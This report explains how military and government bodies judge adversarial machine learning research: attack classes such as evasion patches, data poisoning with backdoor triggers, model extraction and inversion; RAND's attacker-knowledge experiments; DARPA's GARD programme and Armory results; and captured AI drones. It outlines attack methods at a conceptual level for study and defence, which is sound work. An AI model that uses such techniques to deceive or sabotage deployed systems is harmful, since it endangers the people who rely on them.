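# How defence organisations assess adversarial machine learning research for operational use

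## Attacks on machine learning and what an assessor must decide

Adversarial machine learning is the study of deliberate attacks on systems that learn from data, and of defences against them. It began in 2004, when researchers showed that spammers could alter their messages to get past simple filters. The field grew quickly after 2013, when two groups independently found a general way to compute small changes to an image that make a neural network, the kind of model behind most image recognition, give a wrong answer. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reports that more than 11,354 papers on the subject were posted to a single preprint server between 2021 and July 2024.

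Armed forces have a stake in this literature because they use the same kind of model. US-led operations in Iraq and Syria have used computer vision to pick out people and objects of interest. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Alhajjar, 2022), written for NATO's air power centre, argued that carefully computed attacks might be rare in everyday life but that militaries should expect them, because their systems operate where the other side has the time, the motive and often better control of the terrain. Most of the papers, though, report laboratory work, so somebody in a defence organisation, here called the assessor, has to decide which attacks matter outside the laboratory.

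### How a change to the input alters the label

A computer stores an image as a long list of numbers recording the brightness of each pixel. A classifier is a formula with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers, called weights. It combines the pixel values with the weights, layer after layer, to produce a score for each possible label, such as tank, truck or bus, and chooses the label with the highest score. A training program sets the weights by running labelled examples through the classifier and adjusting the weights a little each time so that the correct label scores higher.

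Training produces a set of statistical patterns that happened to separate the labels in the training images. The Belfer Center's *Attacking Artificial Intelligence*, a 2019 policy report from Harvard, stresses that a model which recognises stop signs almost perfectly still has no concept of a stop sign. It has only those patterns, and no data set can contain every alteration an opponent might make.

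An attacker keeps the model's weights fixed and adjusts the image, the reverse of what happens in training. For an image x and a model f, the attacker looks for a change δ, smaller than some limit ε, such that f(x + δ) ≠ f(x). The limit is often small enough that a person would not notice the change.

A simplified example shows why a tiny change to an image can be enough to mislead a model. Suppose a score is a weighted sum over 10,000 pixels, each with a weight of 0.01 or −0.01, and the attacker shifts every pixel by 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, always in the direction that lowers the score. The score falls by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1, which may well change the ranking of the labels. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out and would typically move the score by about 0.01. This is why a model can tolerate dirt, grain and bad light but fail on a computed pattern that is no stronger.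 Real networks are more complicated than a sum, and the cause of the weakness is not settled. Vassilev and colleagues cite one explanation, that models rely on features which predict the label well but do not correspond to anything in human perception.

The assessor also cannot wait for a fix. The defences that have held up best all reduce accuracy, increase computing time or do both. Many others have failed, including 13 published defences that one team of researchers broke by designing an attack for each.

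### Four classes of attack

The taxonomy sorts attacks by the type of AI system, the stage at which the attacker interferes, and the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. The latest final edition is from March 2025. NIST (2026) released a draft successor on 9 November, with comments open until 18 December. The draft focuses on attacks against agentic systems (AI that takes actions as well as giving answers). Four classes of attack from the 2025 edition cover most of what a military assessor meets.

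An evasion attack makes a trained model give a wrong output by changing its input, without changing the model itself. Alhajjar gives the examples of a classifier that labels an enemy fighter jet as a bird and, more alarmingly, an autonomous weapon that mistakes friendly vehicles for hostile ones.

A poisoning attack happens earlier. The attacker tampers with the training data, or with the model before it is used, so that the model later fails or responds to a hidden trigger. In the Belfer Center's example, a military is training a system to detect aircraft, and its enemy may try to corrupt the process so that the finished detector overlooks certain types. If the attack uses a trigger, it is called a backdoor, and the detector works normally until a particular marking appears in the picture. A backdoor is demanding for the attacker, who must have access to the training process and later be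 able to place the marking in the scene.

In model extraction, an attacker tries to learn about a model by submitting inputs, recording the outputs and using them to build an imitation. An exact copy is out of reach, but the imitation usually behaves much like the original. In the obvious military case, engineers could show a captured drone's recognition system thousands of pictures and train a substitute on its outputs. If they can read the model file directly off the drone, that is ordinary theft and extraction is unnecessary. The Belfer Center expects such captures to become routine as forces run more AI on equipment in the field. Vassilev and colleagues point out that extraction is often a step towards another attack, typically evasion.

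Model inversion uses a trained model to recover information about its training data. The taxonomy classifies it as data reconstruction, though it recovers only a typical representative of a class, which resembles the training images but does not copy any of them. In a hypothetical military case, an opponent who captured a missile-launcher detector might recover a rough picture of what it responds to, and infer which variant of the launcher the other side had photographed, or from what angle. The Belfer Center raises a similar concern when it says that the individual samples used to train a weapon system themselves become secrets.

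### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the target model, including its weights and training data. In a black-box attack, the attacker has no access to the model's inner workings. A range of "gray-box" cases falls between the two. For example, the attacker might know the network's design but not its weights.

A paper can correctly describe its attack as black-box and still assume access that a military attacker would not have. Under the definition that Vassilev and colleagues use, a black-box attacker may still be able to send queries to the model and read the answers, and they report that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. It is easy to send that many to a commercial service on the internet, but an opponent's targeting system on a closed network does not answer queries from outside.

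An enemy who cannot access the target system must rely almost entirely on transfer, in which an attack built on one model also works against another. The attacker trains a substitute model, computes a white-box attack on it, and applies the result to the real target. Transfer works because models trained for the same task tend to learn similar boundaries between labels. How well it works depends on how vulnerable the target is and how complex the substitute is.

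Early evasion attacks slightly altered every pixel of an image file, which is impossible for an attacker who can only change what the camera sees. Such an attacker can instead use an adversarial patch, a printed or painted pattern computed to make an image-recognition model miss or misname an object. The patch can be conspicuous because it does not have to fool people. To help such objects work from more than one viewpoint, researchers compute the pattern over many simulated angles and distances at once. A well-known related example is a 3D-printed turtle whose patterned shell led a classifier to label it a rifle.

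### Where an attack enters a military system

*Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND Corporation study by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, concluded that attacks meant to hide objects pose less risk to US defence than the academic literature implies. It sets out a useful model of the whole detection chain, from sensors to analysts. One side, Blue, is searching for a valuable asset that the other side, Red, wants to hide. Blue has three kinds of sensor: optical cameras, synthetic aperture radar (which builds an image from radar echoes) and receivers that intercept signals. The sensors produce far more data than people can look at, so AI models search each stream. A fusion system then combines the detections to judge whether the asset is present, and analysts review the positive results.

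| Stage | What happens | Where an attack can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Training, before the mission | Engineers collect and label data and fit the model | Poisoning of the data, the training code or a supplier's model |
| Scene | The target stands in the open or under cover | Evasion by patch, paint or reflective surface; a backdoor's trigger |
| Sensor | A camera, radar or receiver turns the scene into data | Evasion by altered signals, which the receiver must actually record |
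| Network | Data travels to the model | Evasion by direct changes to the data, after a break-in |
| Model | The model scores each input | Extraction or inversion, by queries or from captured equipment |
| Fusion | Software combines the sensors' results | Attacks on enough sensors at once to change the joint result |
| Analyst | A person checks the detections | False alarms in numbers that exhaust the reviewers |

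Many published attacks enter at the network stage, because a researcher in a laboratory can edit the file directly. Zhang and colleagues set this route aside because Red would already have to be inside Blue's network to use it, and from there could do more destructive things than adjust pixels. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) similarly argues that, given cyber access, an ordinary attack on the AI part of a system is often more practical than a mathematical one. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the US Air Force, accordingly treats strong cyber defence as the first protection against many, probably most, adversarial attacks.

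An attacker can change the scene a vision system observes without breaking into anything, so a computer security team would have no intrusion to record. *First, Manage Security Threats to Machine Learning* (Waltzman and Szayna, 2019) mentions an experiment in which merely rotating a revolver led a vision system to label it a mousetrap.

Alhajjar recommends keeping people involved so that they can recognise an attack and correct the system. But in the chain above, people review what the models have flagged, so their review protects much better against false alarms than against concealment. If a decoy triggers a false detection, an analyst will see it and may catch the error, though checking takes time. If the models miss a launcher, the analyst has nothing to review unless another sensor picks it up.

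### From a result in a paper to a threat

The reasoning that leads from the literature to a military conclusion can be set out in steps:

1. The attack works in a published experiment.
2. An enemy could obtain the access and knowledge that it needs.
3. It would survive field conditions, such as distance, weather, movement and a real sensor.
4. It would do more than cheaper methods, such as netting, decoys or jamming.
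5. Therefore it is a military threat or, in one's own hands, a weapon.

A paper normally supplies little beyond the first premise. The assessor must test the middle three, which concern access, field conditions and advantage. Together they come close to what planners call operational feasibility, which is whether a real force could prepare and deliver the attack in time, at acceptable cost, and with a useful military effect.

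It is easy to describe an attack without checking the assumptions behind it. The Belfer Center's report opens with a terrorist who paralyses a city's traffic using $1.50 worth of tape, because self-driving cars read the taped stop signs as green lights. The report later argues that attackers can get access to a model by downloading an open one, stealing a private one or building a copy. But the scenario also assumes that the tape would work on different cars, at different speeds and in different light, and that taping a sign would serve a saboteur better than removing it.

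The conclusion follows only if every premise holds, so moderate doubts add up. If access, survival in the field and advantage each had an independent 50% chance of holding, all three would hold one time in eight. In practice the premises are not independent, because a weakness in one can undermine the next. An attacker who knows little about the target must rely on a pattern developed against another model transferring to it. If the pattern transfers weakly, field conditions can more easily erase its effect, and a weak effect is unlikely to beat a camouflage net. Scoring each premise separately can therefore make an attack look better than it is.

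There is some civilian evidence on whether computed attacks give an attacker an advantage over simpler methods. Vassilev and colleagues describe a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages that had marked 4,600 samples as uncertain. Researchers found 100 adversarial examples among them, all made by cropping, masking or blurring images rather than by computed attacks. A state could use more sophisticated mathematics than these criminals, but they were real attackers, free to choose, and they chose the simple method. An illustration by Waltzman and Szayna also suggests that simple methods can be enough. In their story, an enemy uses grenade flashes to make a tank brigade's vision system register cannon fire, and the brigade fires on its own side. They adapted the story from a real event in which the tanks had no such system and the deception worked on people.

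### Two purposes, two standards of proof

An organisation may assess an attack to protect its own systems or to use it against someone else's, and the same paper can earn opposite verdicts for these two purposes. A defender owns the target, so it can run a white-box attack on the real model with the real sensor, assume as a precaution that the enemy has perfect knowledge, and see how severe the damage gets. Vassilev and colleagues give this worst-case testing as the main reason for studying white-box attacks. A single credible route to serious harm may justify spending on protection. Even if the advantage premise fails, the defender still has a problem, because a detector that a cheap net can defeat is vulnerable.

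The attacker has to work from intelligence, captured equipment and guesswork, yet needs a reliable method, since a crew's lives may depend on the patch above them. Feedback is also poor, because if no missile arrives, the patch may have worked or nobody may have been looking. The effect may not last either. Zhang and colleagues observe that once a defender detects an attack, updating the model against that specific example is often trivial. The Belfer Center expects attackers to save such methods for moments of extreme importance for much the same reason, so having seen no attacks is only limited reassurance for a defender. Exercises can provide some of the missing evidence, and SABER, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, exists to attack military AI under operational conditions.

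A verdict, favourable or not, has to reach the people who train and plan. Doctrine is the set of officially approved principles by which a force fights and trains. It might direct commanders to assume that AI is searching imagery of their positions, and to conceal themselves accordingly. A concept of operations is narrower and describes how a capability would be used in a mission, by whom and in what order. For an adversarial patch, it would have to state who finds out which model the opponent is running, who makes the pattern, which vehicles carry it, and what the crews do if the opponent updates the model the night before the mission.

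## How defence bodies keep track of the research

Assessors can judge only the attacks that somebody has noticed, and the literature has grown too large for one office to read. Counts usually start from a list of papers on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a model. The list is kept by Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher who has broken many published defences. Zhang and colleagues charted its yearly totals, which rose from almost nothing in 2013 to over 1,000 by about 2020. *Adversarial AI* (Hinton, 2023), an article for Britain's Alan Turing Institute, gives slightly higher figures of more than 1,000 papers in 2019 and more than 1,500 in 2020.

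Carlini stopped updating the list in September 2025, at 13,697 entries. A research group at Waseda University in Japan now continues it, according to the university's *New pages*, and had added 2,806 papers by 1 September 2026, or about eight a day. Reading them all at half a day each would occupy about six people full time, not counting any time spent reproducing results. The total includes attacks on chatbots, so it is not directly comparable with the 2020 figures. The August batch ranges from clothing designed to defeat person detectors to attacks on chest X-ray models and automated trading.

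A program selects these papers by comparing their wording with that of Carlini's entries, and leaves out any that score below 40%. It could miss a new kind of attack described in unfamiliar terms, which might be the one a military reader most needs to see. The Waseda group also keeps a list on the security of drones, vehicles and robots, sorted by type of machine, which is closer to what an armed force would want.

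### Funding the research: GARD

An agency that pays for research sees the results early and can influence which questions researchers study. The best-documented case is Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), a DARPA programme that began in 2019. DARPA's *Defending Against Adversarial Artificial Intelligence* (2019) reported that existing defences protected only against particular attacks chosen in advance. GARD was to produce a theory of what makes a system defensible, defences that work against broad classes of attack, and a test bed for comparing them in realistic scenarios.

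*Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019), the call for proposals that started DARPA's programme of the same name, set out 48 months of work in three phases. Researchers would start with single sensors, move on to several sensors at once, and finish with mixed sensor types and defences that adapt during an attack. Intel and the Georgia Institute of Technology led one team under a four-year, multimillion-dollar award.

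The call also contractually required the team that built the test bed to follow the literature. The team had to add new attacks as researchers published them, adapt them to physical or black-box conditions where necessary, and maintain a library of working versions. Each phase had to include at least one physical-world test.

Teams in GARD could use only published attacks. DARPA also excluded attacks on military systems and any extension to military data, because it regarded GARD as basic research. The programme could therefore establish how a defence behaved on public images and recordings, but others had to find out whether the result held for a particular targeting system. In 2020, the trade publication FlightGlobal reported that DARPA was separately seeking ideas for new attacks on machine vision that work without the training data or the model's design.

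DARPA set numerical targets for the defences. Let N be a model's accuracy when nobody attacks it, and P its accuracy under attack with no defence. Let M be its accuracy under attack with the new defence, and B its accuracy under attack with an established one. The two main scores were:

- Defense Figure of Merit = (M − P) / (N − P), the share of the lost accuracy that the new defence restores.
- Defense Improvement over Baseline Defense = (M − P) / (B − P), the new defence's gain divided by the established defence's gain.

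Suppose an attack cuts accuracy from 90% to 10%, an established defence restores it to 30%, and a new defence restores it to 50%. The new defence scores 0.5 on the first measure because it recovers 40 of the 80 points lost, and 2 on the second because it recovers twice the established defence's 20 points. For still images, the targets rose from 0.3 and 1.3 in the first phase to 0.95 and 3 in the last. For sound and video, the final targets were 0.95 and 100. Even a defence that restores all the lost accuracy can score 100 on the second measure only if the established defence restores no more than 1% of the loss.

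### Armory and what GARD delivered

The test bed, called Armory, runs a chosen attack against a chosen defence in a fixed scenario, so that different laboratories can compare results. DARPA (2021) released it to the public along with three other resources:

- the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library of attacks and defences that began outside the programme;
- APRICOT, a set of images for studying how well physical patches work against object detectors;
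- a Google collection of defences already known to be broken, on which researchers can practise finding faults.

Two Six Technologies, IBM, MITRE, the University of Chicago and Google Research produced the tools for DARPA's GARD programme. Bruce Draper, who managed GARD, wanted the field to copy cryptography, where open attempts to break systems have improved the technology. DARPA had found that developers often expected a defence to work against a range of attacks, but it failed when the attack changed slightly.

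Several of Armory's scenarios resemble military tasks, though they use public data. Armory's *Scenarios* gives results for standard models with and without a very simple defence, compressing the image or video before it reaches the model. The table shows some of these results on a scale of 0 to 100, and the last column applies GARD's first measure to them.

| Task | Attack | No attack | Attack | Attack, with compression | Share of loss restored |
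|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying overhead scenes | Faint change to the whole image | 93 | 6 | 40 | 0.39 |
| Classifying overhead scenes | Patch, up to 25% of the image | 93 | 23 | 21 | −0.03 |
| Detecting objects in satellite images | Patch, 50 × 50 pixels | 28.4 | 14.2 | 13.9 | −0.02 |
| Classifying land from radar and optical images | Patch on one sensor's data, 5% of the image | 58.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
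| Recognising actions in video | Very faint change to frames | 92 | 0 | 79 | 0.86 |
| Recognising actions in video | Patch, 10% of the image | 92 | 2 | 1 | −0.01 |

Compression discards fine detail, so it removes some of the faint changes. It does nothing useful against the patches, which are the kind of attack open to an enemy who can alter only the scene. On the overhead images, this crude defence scored 0.39 against the faint changes, which would have passed GARD's first-phase mark of 0.3, but it made results slightly worse against the patches. The 0.39 overstates the protection, because the testers computed that attack on the undefended model, and an attacker who expected compression could have allowed for it.

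Zhang and colleagues expected that a system with several kinds of sensor would probably defeat an attack on one of them. In Armory's test, a patch on either the radar or the optical data alone reduced a sensor-fusion model's accuracy to zero. That model combined the two streams inside a single network rather than comparing separate detections afterwards. The testers also edited the data directly, so the result does not establish that anyone could do the same through a real radar. Even so, "uses several sensors" is too vague a description for an assessor to rely on.

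By March 2024, DARPA had passed some of GARD's tools to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which promotes the use of AI across the Pentagon. Matt Turek, a senior DARPA official, called the resulting defences state of the art. His remarks in DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) include no scores against the 2019 targets, so they do not show how close GARD came to meeting them. The Pentagon requested $10 million for the programme in fiscal 2024 and nothing for 2025, because the work was ending.

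The Pentagon's operational testers also knew about the tools. DOT&E's *GARD* (2022), a notice on the website of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, described the programme and listed what it had released, but it is not evidence that the testers used the tools in a test. The tools also have to be kept current, because a library of published attacks loses value quickly when nobody adds new ones. Armory's original code repository now carries a notice that reserves it for GARD's own researchers, and Ecosyste.ms' *ARMORY Adversarial Robustness Evaluation Test Bed* records no change to the code for more than two years.

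### Government laboratories and the working group

Scientists inside government can try published methods on problems that most university researchers ignore. Shipp, Clouse and colleagues (2020) worked at the National Security Agency's cybersecurity laboratory, the Army Cyber Institute, two Army research centres and the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, then the Pentagon's main AI office. Their paper, *Advancing the Research and Development of Assured Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, reported that most defences that performed well on images and spam had limited success in protecting computer networks, which someone following only the image research would have missed.

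A paper introduced the Adversarial AI Working Group, a forum for the US defence department and intelligence agencies. Its members wanted to avoid duplicating each other's work, tell one another about existing projects, and find users for promising results. They chose three topics: how robustness to attack relates to wider ideas of trustworthy AI, how to protect a whole system, and how weaknesses differ between types of model. The paper credits GARD and TrojAI, an intelligence-community programme on hidden backdoors, with leading the field.

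Although the group's purpose was cooperative, it was critical of the literature. It found that most research protected only the model and neglected the rest of the system, and that nobody had adequately worked out how to evaluate a model's security or which countermeasure suited which risk. Shipp and colleagues noted that a simple change to the training procedure could make a previously successful poisoning attack fail. They wanted researchers to give every attack the same budget, choose targets at random and report statistics, because a single striking example proves little. An assessor could apply the same standard to any study of an attack. The paper sets out a plan but reports no test results, and it mentions no power to delay a purchase or order a test.

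### Universities, allies and returning officers

The US Air Force and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology founded their AI Accelerator in 2019, with $15 million a year from the service. Its work included looking for weaknesses in AI and ways to harden systems against manipulation. The Air Force had a direct interest in this research because it was planning uncrewed aircraft that would fly alongside fighters under AI control. Will Roper, then the service's head of acquisition, told reporters that MIT scientists could alter a picture of an airliner so that a leading algorithm labelled it a pig. His example leaves open whether the technique would work on an aircraft in flight.

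Partnerships also train people, who then need an organisation to join. Rena DeHenre, an Air Force intelligence officer, returned from a fellowship at MIT and asked which organisation defended the service's algorithms. Lieutenant General Mary O'Brien, the deputy chief of staff for intelligence and cyber operations, recalled answering that "that organization doesn't exist in the Air Force. You're it!" The exchange appears in Defense One's *Vulnerabilities May Slow Air Force's Adoption of Artificial Intelligence*, a report on a September 2021 conference. DeHenre had just published an article calling for an AI red team drawn from the military's own ranks. By then the Air Force had been funding the Accelerator for two years, but it still had no office that could use the findings.

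Britain has tried to put researchers and government users in the same organisation. In November 2024, the minister Pat McFadden announced the Laboratory for AI Security Research at a NATO cyber defence conference. The laboratory brings together government departments and agencies, the University of Oxford, the Alan Turing Institute, Queen's University Belfast and the innovation company Plexal. Plexal's *Exploring the future of AI security as LASR Lates launches in London* gives a partner's view, so it is better evidence of the laboratory's membership than of its achievements.

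NATO pools research through the standing panels of its Science and Technology Organization. Scientists from member states form a task group on a subject, typically for about three years, and write a joint report. This gives a small country access to expertise it could not fund alone. However, the process is slow for a field in which, at the current rate, more than 8,000 papers would appear during one group's term.

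### Commissioned studies and officers' reviews

A defence ministry can commission a study to answer its own questions. The Office of the Secretary of Defense sponsored the work by Zhang and colleagues, who finished in August 2021. After a security review, the report appeared in December 2022, by which time some 2,000 more papers had probably come out in the field. The audio attack the team chose to test did not work reliably when played through the air, but during the study another team published one that did, at least in a quiet laboratory.

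The sponsor also influenced the study's scope. It advised on the three types of sensor, and its preferences, along with limits on time and money, led the researchers to study only attacks that hide objects and leave decoys for later work. Readers who remember the study's reassuring conclusion can easily forget that it doesn't cover decoys, which an enemy might also use.

Zhang and colleagues recommended a more permanent arrangement in which the Pentagon would monitor the literature, list the information and equipment that each type of attack requires, and reproduce attacks in simulation or physically to see which ones matter. Such a list would let an assessor set aside hundreds of papers at once. For example, if an attack needs the target's exact weights and the enemy has no way to get them, the assessor can put off reviewing new versions with the same requirement. The entry would need updating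 if the enemy captured a system.

Officers also review the field for their colleagues. *Artificial Intelligence, Real Risks* (Starck, Bierbrauer and Maxwell, 2022) explains four categories of attack for readers of West Point's Modern War Institute. An article like this can reach commanders who don't read technical papers, and it appears sooner than an official report would. But it is unofficial opinion, as the institute's disclaimer makes clear, and nobody has to act on it.

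### Publication bias, secrecy and self-assessment

Researchers have more reason to publish a success than a failure. When Zhang and colleagues tried to reproduce published attacks, many worked but some did not, and they concluded that some results in the literature were probably cherry-picked. Papers proposing defences against such attacks have the same problem. Carlini's *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian* (2023) describes an attack that reduced a defended model's accuracy to 0%, although a leading security conference had accepted the defence. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) describes attacks that broke 13 defences, each published with its inventors' own evaluation.

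Papers that overstate an attack make military AI look more fragile than it is, while those that overstate a defence make it look safer. An assessor who distrusts only the attack papers will therefore overestimate the AI's safety. The problem has persisted. Rando, Zhang and colleagues argued in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (2025) that weak evaluations had held back progress even on simple image problems, and that research on language models was in a worse state.

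Easy data can mislead in a similar way. MSTAR, a public set of military radar images, contains images cropped to centre each vehicle. Models identify these vehicles with more than 99% accuracy, but they do less well when they must first find the vehicle in a larger scene, as in a real search. Carlini et al. found a comparable gap in *AutoAdvExBench*, where AI agents defeated 87% of the defences written as exercises but 37% of those from real research. The models they used are now well behind the best, so the 37% figure would probably be higher today. If so, agents could help an understaffed office check far more papers than it can now.

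Secrecy keeps some of the most relevant evidence from outsiders. Zhang and colleagues advised the Pentagon to measure attacks on the models it actually uses, and the results of such tests would very likely be classified. They also observed that researchers publish most developments in this field openly, which is not the case for cyberattacks. But outsiders can count only the developments they can see, and states have reason to hold back their best attacks, so a lack of published attacks on a fielded system does not show that it is safe. Secrecy also makes it harder for insiders to find flaws in their own defences. The team that broke the 13 defences could examine the source code of every one, and far fewer people would be able to do that for a classified defence.

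A funder may also have to judge the field it funds. DARPA guarded against the most obvious conflict of interest by barring any organisation that developed GARD's defences from building the test bed, and by giving the evaluations to a separate government evaluator. But DARPA still chose the problem, the exclusions and the targets. When it launched the programme, it warned of "chaos" if attack methods matured, and five years later one of its officials praised the defences. Both judgements may be right, but they came from an organisation with a programme to justify. Zhang and colleagues, who had no such programme, rated the danger lower, though they too worked for a Pentagon sponsor.

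The number of independent sources can also be smaller than it looks. Alhajjar, Maxwell and Nathaniel Bastian co-wrote a 2020 paper on attacks against network intrusion detectors. Alhajjar later wrote the 2022 article for NATO's air power centre, Maxwell co-wrote the West Point review, and Bastian co-wrote the working group's paper. An assessor who finds the same warning in all three should not count it as three independent opinions.

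## What the attacker must know and be able to reach

The attacker must know enough about the model to compute a change that misleads it, and must be able to get that change into the model's input. An enemy may meet only one of these requirements. The owner of a missile launcher can paint it in any pattern but may know nothing about the software used to find it. A spy might steal that software and still have no way to alter the images it receives.

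### The RAND study's question and limits

The best evidence on how much knowledge helps an attacker comes from Zhang and colleagues. They asked which attacks a hostile actor could carry out, what knowledge and resources it would need, how well the attacks would work, and whether using several kinds of sensor would defeat them.

In their scenario, Blue searches for an asset that Red wants to hide. They assume that Red knows Blue relies on AI to search its sensor data. They also assume that at least one of Blue's sensors picks up the asset in some form, so the contest is over whether the software recognises the asset.

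The study leaves out decoys and attacks delivered through Blue's network, but in many experiments the team edited the data directly to give Red its best case. The results below therefore show the benefit of knowledge to an attacker who can already edit every pixel. The team tested printed patches separately, with a drone.

### What knowledge was worth

The experiment used CIFAR-10, a public collection of about 60,000 tiny photographs divided equally among ten classes, such as cars, ships and dogs. A small neural network, standing in for Blue's model, labelled 73% of them correctly. Public models do much better, but the team chose a simple one to save time because it had to train many models.

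Red attacked by shifting every pixel slightly in the direction that made the model's answer worse. When Red did not have Blue's weights, it built the attack on a substitute model and relied on it also working against Blue's. When Red lacked other information, such as the network's architecture (its design), the researchers made it work from a wrong guess.

| What Red knew | Points of accuracy Blue lost | Accuracy left |
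|---|---|---|
| Everything, including the weights | 65 | 8% |
| Training data and architecture | 63 | 10% |
| Training data only | 57 | 16% |
| Architecture only | 58 | 15% |
| Neither | 55 | 18% |

Surprisingly, Red's least informed attacker did 85% as much damage as the fully informed one. A model with 18% accuracy is only slightly better than random guessing among ten classes, which would score 10%. Zhang and colleagues judged that either attacker would do enough damage to disrupt Blue's operations.

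The order is slightly irregular, because knowing only the architecture helped Red one point more than having only the training data. A gap that small could easily come from the random values with which training starts, so it does not show that the architecture is the more valuable secret. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, suggest checking that an attacker who gains information never does worse, since it can always ignore what it has learned. The RAND figures pass this check, because neither of the two attackers who are out of order knew everything the other did.

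Compared with knowing neither the data nor the architecture, knowing the data added 2 points, knowing the architecture added 3, and knowing both added 8. Knowing the weights as well added only 2 more. The weights still deserve protection, because a thief who gets them will usually get the architecture too, and can then go from the bottom row of the table to the top.

The test probably made the attack easier for an uninformed attacker than it would be in practice. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Red's substitute model came out very similar to Blue's because CIFAR-10 is so uniform. When they repeated the attack after heavily blurring Red's training images to imitate a different sensor, Blue's accuracy rose only from 18% to 20%. A real enemy's training images could differ more from Blue's. Red can photograph its own launcher as often as it likes, but it may have no pictures taken by Blue's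 sensors from Blue's distances.

This experiment is in some tension with the study's key findings, which give "high knowledge requirements" as one reason attacks are hard to design and deploy. According to a note, revealing design details gave Red only minor advantages in the test. The case for low risk therefore depends more on what Red can reach, and on how hard it is to build a good substitute, than on Blue keeping its design secret.

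### Spare models and scrambled inputs

If Blue learned that someone had stolen its model, it could switch to a spare. In the version that Zhang and colleagues tested, Blue divides its training data into parts, trains a separate model on each part, fields one and keeps the others in reserve. A spare differs from the stolen model, so the thief must again rely on attacks transferring from one model to another.

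Splitting the data means each model learns from fewer examples. Under the same black-box attack, a model trained on all the data kept 18% accuracy, while three models trained on a third of the data each kept only 10–12%. A full-data model kept 8% once Red had stolen it. Having spare models therefore gains 2 to 4 percentage points of accuracy if a theft happens and loses 6 to 8 if it doesn't, so the spares are worth having only if Blue thinks theft is at least 60–80% likely and would notice it.

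A simpler option would be to train the spare on all the data, starting from new random values. In the experiment, an attack computed on a model trained this way left Blue with 10%. That is about as good as the divided spares offer after a theft, and this option has no drawback if no theft occurs.

The other defence scrambles the input, for instance by shuffling an image's pixels in a secret order before the model receives it. This made Red's attacks much less effective, however much Red knew about the model. But shuffling breaks up the local patterns, such as edges, that networks of this type recognise, and accuracy fell by 20%. If that means percentage points, as it does elsewhere in the study, the model would drop from 73% to 53% on ordinary images. Blue would lose that accuracy even if no attack ever came. The secret order also has to be stored wherever the model runs, so an enemy who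 captured the equipment might get both the model and the order.

### The case that papers assume unrealistic attackers

Even the least informed attacker in the RAND experiment could edit every pixel, which few real enemies can do. In a broader criticism of the research in 2018, Gilmer and colleagues found well over fifty papers on defences that followed the same rules: the attacker receives a randomly chosen image, may change it only within a small limit, and wins if the model makes a mistake. They called these contests "toy games" that matched no specific security problem.

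"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" (2018) found no real product or service whose attacker would need to make a change that nobody could detect. People who illegally stream boxing matches crop the picture to get past copyright filters, and their viewers don't mind. Spammers compose their images from scratch, so they have no original to match. Someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over, which works in any light and takes no knowledge of machine learning.

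For a military case, the papers often assume that the attacker has too much access and too little freedom. Red's launcher must still work, but Red can cover it, move it, paint it garishly or park it beside something else.

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) reports no evidence that any of the incidents in a public database of AI incidents involved gradients or adversarial examples. A gradient measures how each small change to an input would affect the model's answer, and calculating it requires either the model or a substitute.

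Facebook's spam detection has several layers. The first layers block large-scale attacks, including repeated queries, and the system doesn't respond instantly, so a spammer gets little useful feedback. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector with as few queries as possible, the winners used 320 queries but were the last to submit, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied on their own expertise. Papers that measure an attack by its number of queries miss this difference in human effort. Of 88 papers on adversarial machine learning from four leading security conferences, only three gave a cost in dollars, and none counted people's time.

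*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same argument about software that detects network intrusions, which outsiders can neither inspect nor query. But it cites Apruzzese and colleagues for the lack of real cases, and *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* cites them for its claim that ordinary cyberattacks are more practical, so all three papers rely on the same evidence on this point.

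That evidence is also mostly about criminals. When Apruzzese and colleagues presented the work in 2023, they asked whether real attackers compute gradients and answered, "We cannot prove it (yet)." A public database is unlikely to include a launcher that nobody noticed. A state hiding a launcher may get only one attempt, so it has more reason to compute gradients than a spammer, who can easily send thousands of variations and keep the ones that work.

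### Captured weapons

When a weapon carries its own model into enemy territory, the enemy can recover it and gain the knowledge that the critics say attackers lack. On 6 July 2026, a Russian Molniya drone with an experimental AI targeting system exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three people, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). Ukrainian investigators found an Nvidia Jetson Orin module, a small computer that can run AI on board, in the wreckage. Katola (2026) reported in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* that the object-recognition software was unencrypted and its code still readable.

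An attacker needs the model's weights as well as readable code to have a working copy of the model. A drone that recognises objects without outside help has to carry the weights, and a developer who left the software unencrypted may well have left the weights unencrypted too.

Ukrainian intelligence has found computers from the Nvidia Jetson family in more than one Russian weapon, so engineers who learn to examine one of these weapons will find the next easier to examine. Hubina (2025), in *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*, reported one in the V2U, a strike drone that uses AI to search for and select targets. Defence Intelligence of Ukraine's *Nvidia Jetson microcomputer found in russia's new Monochrome missile* (2026) describes another in an air-launched cruise missile, though the agency says only that it may indicate the use of AI.

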